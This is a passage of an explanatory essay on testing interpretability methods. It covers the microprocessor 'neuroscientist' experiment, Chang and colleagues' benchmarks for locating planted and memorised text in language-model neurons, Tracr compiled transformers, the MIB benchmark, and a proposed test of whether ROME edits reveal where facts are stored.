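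Granger causality came closest to a test of the wiring. It measures whether past activity in one place improves a prediction of activity in another, beyond what the second place's own past allows. Some of the links it found were real. For example, the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, do influence the accumulator, where results collect. But in Pitfall the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

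"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors in a chip to six patterns over time and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose was already known. One pattern followed the chip's clock and another followed the switch between reading and writing memory. Both matches were correct but revealed little about how the chip processes information, so a method can find a real variable without explaining what the system does with it.

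Jonas and Kording could call these results a failure because they already knew how the processor works. Any student of computer architecture can explain that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using its arithmetic unit or registers, stores the result, and starts again. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, the adders of logic gates, and the gates of transistors. Jonas and Kording also mention stricter standards for understanding a system. Lazebnik's standard is being able to fix it, and another is describing a part so accurately that a synthetic replacement would work in its place. They regard knowing where a function is located, at any scale, as only a small first step.

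That is more than someone needs to correct one fact in a model, since the location might be enough. The lesion results failed this easier standard too, because they linked parts of the processor to games that were stored somewhere else.

### Objections to the chip experiment

Jonas and Kording grant much of the objection that a chip is not a brain, and they advise scepticism about generalising from chips to brains. Brain cells are analogue, are far more complicated than transistors, receive many more inputs, and evolved rather than being designed. But Jonas and Kording point out that several of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it is small and deterministic, has a clearer layout, and researchers can run any experiment they like on it. There is no obvious reason to expect a general-purpose method that fails on the chip to do better on a mouse brain.

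This is a good reply for tuning curves and correlations. It is weaker for lesions, because neuroscientists seldom destroy a single cell; they remove areas containing many thousands. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they did not try it. So the experiment is strong evidence against inferring functions from single-part lesions, but much weaker evidence about the lesions neuroscientists usually make.

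Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that one could describe a chip module by module and arrive at the engineer's account, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of modules at all. If it doesn't, the methods' failure to recover the chip's hierarchy is less relevant to neuroscience, though neuroscientists would then have no known form of explanation to aim for.

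Three games are also a poor set of behaviours to test, because starting up any game involves most of what the processor can do. Jonas and Kording agree, and say that lesions would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They add that neuroscientists face the same problem, since hardly any task engages only one function of the brain. The objection is sound, but it applies less to language models, because a researcher can write thousands of prompts that differ only in the subject's name and examine only what changes between them. Completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" still takes several operations, including recognising the name and working out which property the sentence concerns.

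Another objection is that better experiments might have succeeded. Jonas and Kording describe what they tested as the "naïve use" of standard methods, and they blame current approaches, not neuroscientists' abilities. They also applied the methods largely one by one. Newsome and colleagues' case for MT was convincing because they recorded first and then predicted what the current would do. A similar experiment on the chip would use a transistor's activity to predict which games would stop working without it, then check the prediction on a new game. A supposed Donkey Kong transistor would probably fail that test. The chip results are therefore weaker evidence about carefully combined methods than about single methods.

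*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a paper on how to study the brain, accepts the result and calls it sobering. It cites the experiment when it asks whether anyone should try to infer the processes behind behaviour from the machinery. It also stresses that the test depended on knowing the answer beforehand. Researchers have since tried to set up tests on language models where the answer is also known beforehand.

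### Planting sentences in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) built such a test. They used 156 sentences that models trained on older text could not have seen, each defining something that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus.

1. Start from a fresh copy of a trained model.
2. Choose a small share of the MLP neurons at random across all layers.
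3. Train only those neurons' columns of W until the model can recite the sentence, and leave every other weight alone.
4. Give the model to a localization method, which has to pick out the neurons responsible.

The score is recall, the number of planted neurons that the method finds divided by the number planted. Chang and colleagues tested five methods. *Zero-Out* removes one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model then predicts the sentence. *Activations* picks neurons that are very active and have large columns. *Integrated gradients* adds up how much the probability of the right words changes as a layer's activity grows from zero to its normal level. Dai and colleagues had used it to find their "knowledge neurons".

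The other two methods, *Slimming* and *Hard Concrete*, come from research on making networks smaller. They multiply every neuron's activity by a number mᵢ and train these numbers, with the weights frozen, to minimise

loss on the sentence + λ × (penalty for keeping neurons)

In Slimming, the penalty is the sum of the mᵢ. A neuron that keeps a high mᵢ despite the penalty is probably important for reciting the sentence. Hard Concrete works similarly but pushes each mᵢ towards either 0 or 1, because each neuron is either kept or dropped in the final test.

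The table gives the recall when the researchers planted each sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and let each method choose 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Pythia (2.8 billion) | Pythia (6.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Zero-Out | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | not run |
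| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Activations | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All five methods did far better than chance, but none found much more than half of the neurons that held the planted sentence. In GPT-2 XL, about 307 of the 307,200 candidate neurons held it. Hard Concrete found roughly 146 of them, while random choice would usually find none. When Hard Concrete was set to select five times as many neurons in GPT-2 XL, it found 68.0% of the planted ones, but only about one in seven of its selections was correct.

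Zero-Out is the method closest to what Jonas and Kording did to the chip. It did almost as well as the best methods in the smallest model but missed about six out of seven planted neurons in GPT-2 XL, probably because removing one neuron out of 307 makes little difference while the other 306 still work. Chang and colleagues think the methods with trained masks did better because they can drop many neurons at once, whereas the others score each neuron separately. Zero-Out also takes about 8.5 hours on one graphics processor to score the neurons for a single passage in the largest model, while Hard Concrete takes about a minute.

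Recall was lower when Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in ten times as many neurons. When they planted a sentence in 1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons and each method chose 1%, Hard Concrete found 29.7% of the planted neurons and Zero-Out found 4.1%, even though the recall expected from random choice had risen to 1%. They suggest that a sentence is easier to find when it is concentrated in fewer weights. They also acknowledge that the model may not use every neuron they trained, in which case the test would penalize a method for correctly leaving out an unused one.

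### Deleting what a model had memorised

The planting test can't measure how well the methods work on text that a model memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues therefore collected passages that models could continue almost word for word, 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, web addresses and a software licence. They used each method to choose neurons for one passage, removed those neurons, and measured how much of that passage and of all the others the model could still recite.

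The table shows how much the share of correct tokens (words or parts of words) fell after 0.5% of the neurons were removed from every layer except the lowest.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 6.9 billion, target passage | Pythia 6.9 billion, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1% | 4.8% | 57.7% | 14.7% |
| Slimming | 57.8% | 6.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
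| Zero-Out | 46.1% | 4.8% | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8% | 3.4% | 32.3% | 4.9% |
| Activations | 29.5% | 4.7% | 26.8% | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The methods that erased the target best also did the most damage elsewhere, particularly in the larger model. Removing the neurons for one postal address also harmed the model's recall of other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Testing other passages exposed neurons that looked specific to one item but weren't, as testing a fourth or fifth game would have done for Jonas and Kording. This could mean that the methods are imprecise, or that the model uses the same neurons for related passages. In the second case, no method could find neurons used for one passage alone.

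Chang and colleagues also used the deletion test to compare layers. In GPT-2 XL, they used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons to remove, either spread over all the layers but the lowest or from a single layer. Spreading the removal erased the passage much more effectively. The exception was the lowest layer, where removing neurons harmed every passage. They conclude that models store memorised text across many layers. Hochman and colleagues' caution about paths also applies here, because a neuron that helps the model recite a passage may not hold any of it.

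Chang and colleagues defend the deletion test by arguing that removing neurons leaves little freedom to change behaviour, so deletion can succeed only if localization does, whereas editing can succeed without it. They are right that deletion leaves less freedom than editing, and Pan and colleagues' results with random neurons support this. But if localization means finding where the text is stored, deletion can succeed without it, because removing neurons that only recognise the opening words would also disrupt the model's recall of the passage.

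The two benchmarks are more convincing together, because one has a known answer and the other uses natural memories. They agree on the top two methods but not on all the weaker ones, although Chang and colleagues report that both put the five methods in the same order. In both Pythia models, Activations recovered more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did when the sentence was stored in 0.1% of neurons, but it was worse at deleting natural passages. So success at finding planted text predicts success on natural text only roughly, at least among the weaker methods.

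### Compiled transformers

An experimenter who plants a sentence knows which weights changed, but not how those weights work together to produce it. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a program written in RASP, a small language suited to the operations of a transformer, into the weights of a transformer that runs the program. The person who wrote the program therefore knows what the components do and why.

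Suppose somebody compiles a program into a model's weights, and the program uses a table of landmarks and cities to return "Paris" when given "Louvre". The compiler would have to put the table in some MLP, and anyone could inspect the weights to see which one. A localization method that pointed to another MLP would be wrong, and nobody could defend it by saying that the model might store the fact in both places.

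*Tracr* suggests uses for compiled models besides checking tools. Researchers can replace a component of a trained network with a compiled one and see whether the network still works, which applies the strict standard Jonas and Kording mention, a working synthetic replacement. Researchers can also use compiled models to study phenomena from real networks in isolation.

Tracr's compiled models have serious limitations as a test of methods for locating facts. *Tracr* acknowledges that they are less expressive, efficient and realistic than real models, and that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model. A compiled table of cities need not share its weights with a million other facts, as a trained MLP must. It also needs no backup copies, and redundancy of that kind made ablation very hard to interpret. A method may therefore succeed on a compiled model only because the case is easy,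 though failure there still shows a real problem with the method.

### A common benchmark

Until recently, different groups usually tested their localization methods on different models and tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks and five models. The first part tests how well a method finds a task's circuit, the components and connections that matter most for that task. The second tests how well a method finds where a model represents a particular variable, such as which of two names came first in a sentence.

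*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains the scoring. For circuits, the organisers measure faithfulness, which is roughly how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the chosen components work normally. They measure it for circuits of several sizes and take the area under the resulting curve. With invented numbers, suppose that method A keeps 80% of the behaviour with half of the components, and method B keeps 40%. If both keep nothing with no components and everything with all of them, and one joins the points with straight lines, the areas are

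A: (0 + 0.8)/2 × 0.5 + (0.8 + 1)/2 × 0.5 = 0.65

B: (0 + 0.4)/2 × 0.5 + (0.4 + 1)/2 × 0.5 = 0.45

Method A scores higher because it ranks the important components first.

For variables, each submission specifies a place in the model and a way of translating the activations there into features. The organisers then change the variable in those features and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

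In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect from gradients or trained a mask, as Hard Concrete does. Masks also did well in Chang and colleagues' tests, so two quite different benchmarks support them. The best method for locating variables was distributed alignment search (DAS), which needs labelled examples of the variable. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, did no better than the model's own neurons. In the competition, combining several circuit methods helped, as did discarding components whose contribution was unstable. The entries that improved most at locating variables used non-linear functions or small MLPs during training.

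These scores show which methods best predict the effects of interventions, but they are weaker evidence about location. A high score for a circuit shows that its components are enough to produce the behaviour, but more than one set of components can be enough. Hochman and colleagues, for example, found that the same fact survived along either of two paths.

The scores for variables have a different weakness. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, and it found a direction with a strong effect. A more flexible method has more ways to make the behaviour change as expected, so part of its advantage could come from that flexibility and not from finding the variable the model uses. Mueller and colleagues regard the results as a sign of real progress. That seems fair as a claim about how well the methods predict and control a model, but a benchmark would need a control such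 as random weights to rule out flexibility as an explanation for the variable scores.

### How planted information differs from learned information

Chang and colleagues' planted sentences raise the same doubt as Lee and colleagues' planted facts, because ordinary training can change every weight. It may spread a fact over layers, use the same neurons for related facts, or build several routes to the same answer, and nobody can control which of these happens.

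Planting could make localization look easier or harder than it is. The chosen columns had to change enough to hold a whole sentence by themselves, and unusually large changes might be easier to find. But training might place a fact where similar facts already are, which could help a method find it, whereas random columns need not have anything in common.

A memorised sentence is also one fixed string of words, and Chang and colleagues themselves distinguish it from knowledge, which a model should be able to express in many wordings. They looked only at MLP neurons, so their test can't show whether a method would find something stored in attention.

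One way to narrow the gap is to plant information during ordinary training, as Boglioni and colleagues did in *LACUNA*. The locations are still artificial, but the surrounding weights had to adapt to them, as they would to anything else the model learned.

### Using an edit as the locator

The benchmarks above test methods that score components, but they don't test whether a successful ROME edit shows where a fact is stored. Lee and colleagues came close with their unlearning experiment, but they compared two known regions and did not use an edit's success to find an unknown one. Wang and Veitch compared edits at many heads, but without knowing where truthfulness was located or whether it had a particular location.

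A direct test could go as follows.

1. Plant one set of invented facts by training only layer 5, another by training only layer 17, and a third by training only layer 30. Use many wordings, so that the model learns facts and not sentences.
2. Keep only the facts that the model can state in wordings it has not seen.
3. For each fact, make a ROME edit at every layer, always with the same number of search steps.
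4. Name the layer where the edit works best as the fact's location, and count how often this is right. In a model with 48 layers, guessing would be right about 2% of the time.
5. Do the same with causal tracing, so that both methods face the same facts.

A test of ROME has to plant each fact in a single layer, because ROME changes a whole weight matrix. If a fact were planted in scattered neurons, as in Chang and colleagues' test, there would be no single right layer for ROME to edit.

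Such an experiment would also measure the support ratio directly. Hase and colleagues' rewrite scores for GPT-J were above 96% at nearly every layer. If planted facts behaved similarly, and we treat the score as a success rate, the ratio could hardly exceed 100/96, or about 1.04. The harder tests might give a higher ratio. The results in *LACUNA* suggest that an edit might resist relearning only when it hits the right layer. In that case, the researcher would have to locate the fact by testing resistance to relearning, not by checking the model's new answer.

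Comparing the three planted layers distinguishes between the two main positions. If Meng and colleagues' reasoning is right, the best layer to edit should move with the planted layer. If Makelov and colleagues are right that an edit works wherever the subject's identity arrives in time to affect the answer, the best layer should be about the same for all three sets.

A few invented subjects, absent from the model's training data, would make a useful control. ROME can write facts about them too, and one layer will score best, if only by chance. If a locating method picks a layer with equal confidence for these facts and for facts the model learned in training, it is measuring how easy the layer is to edit.
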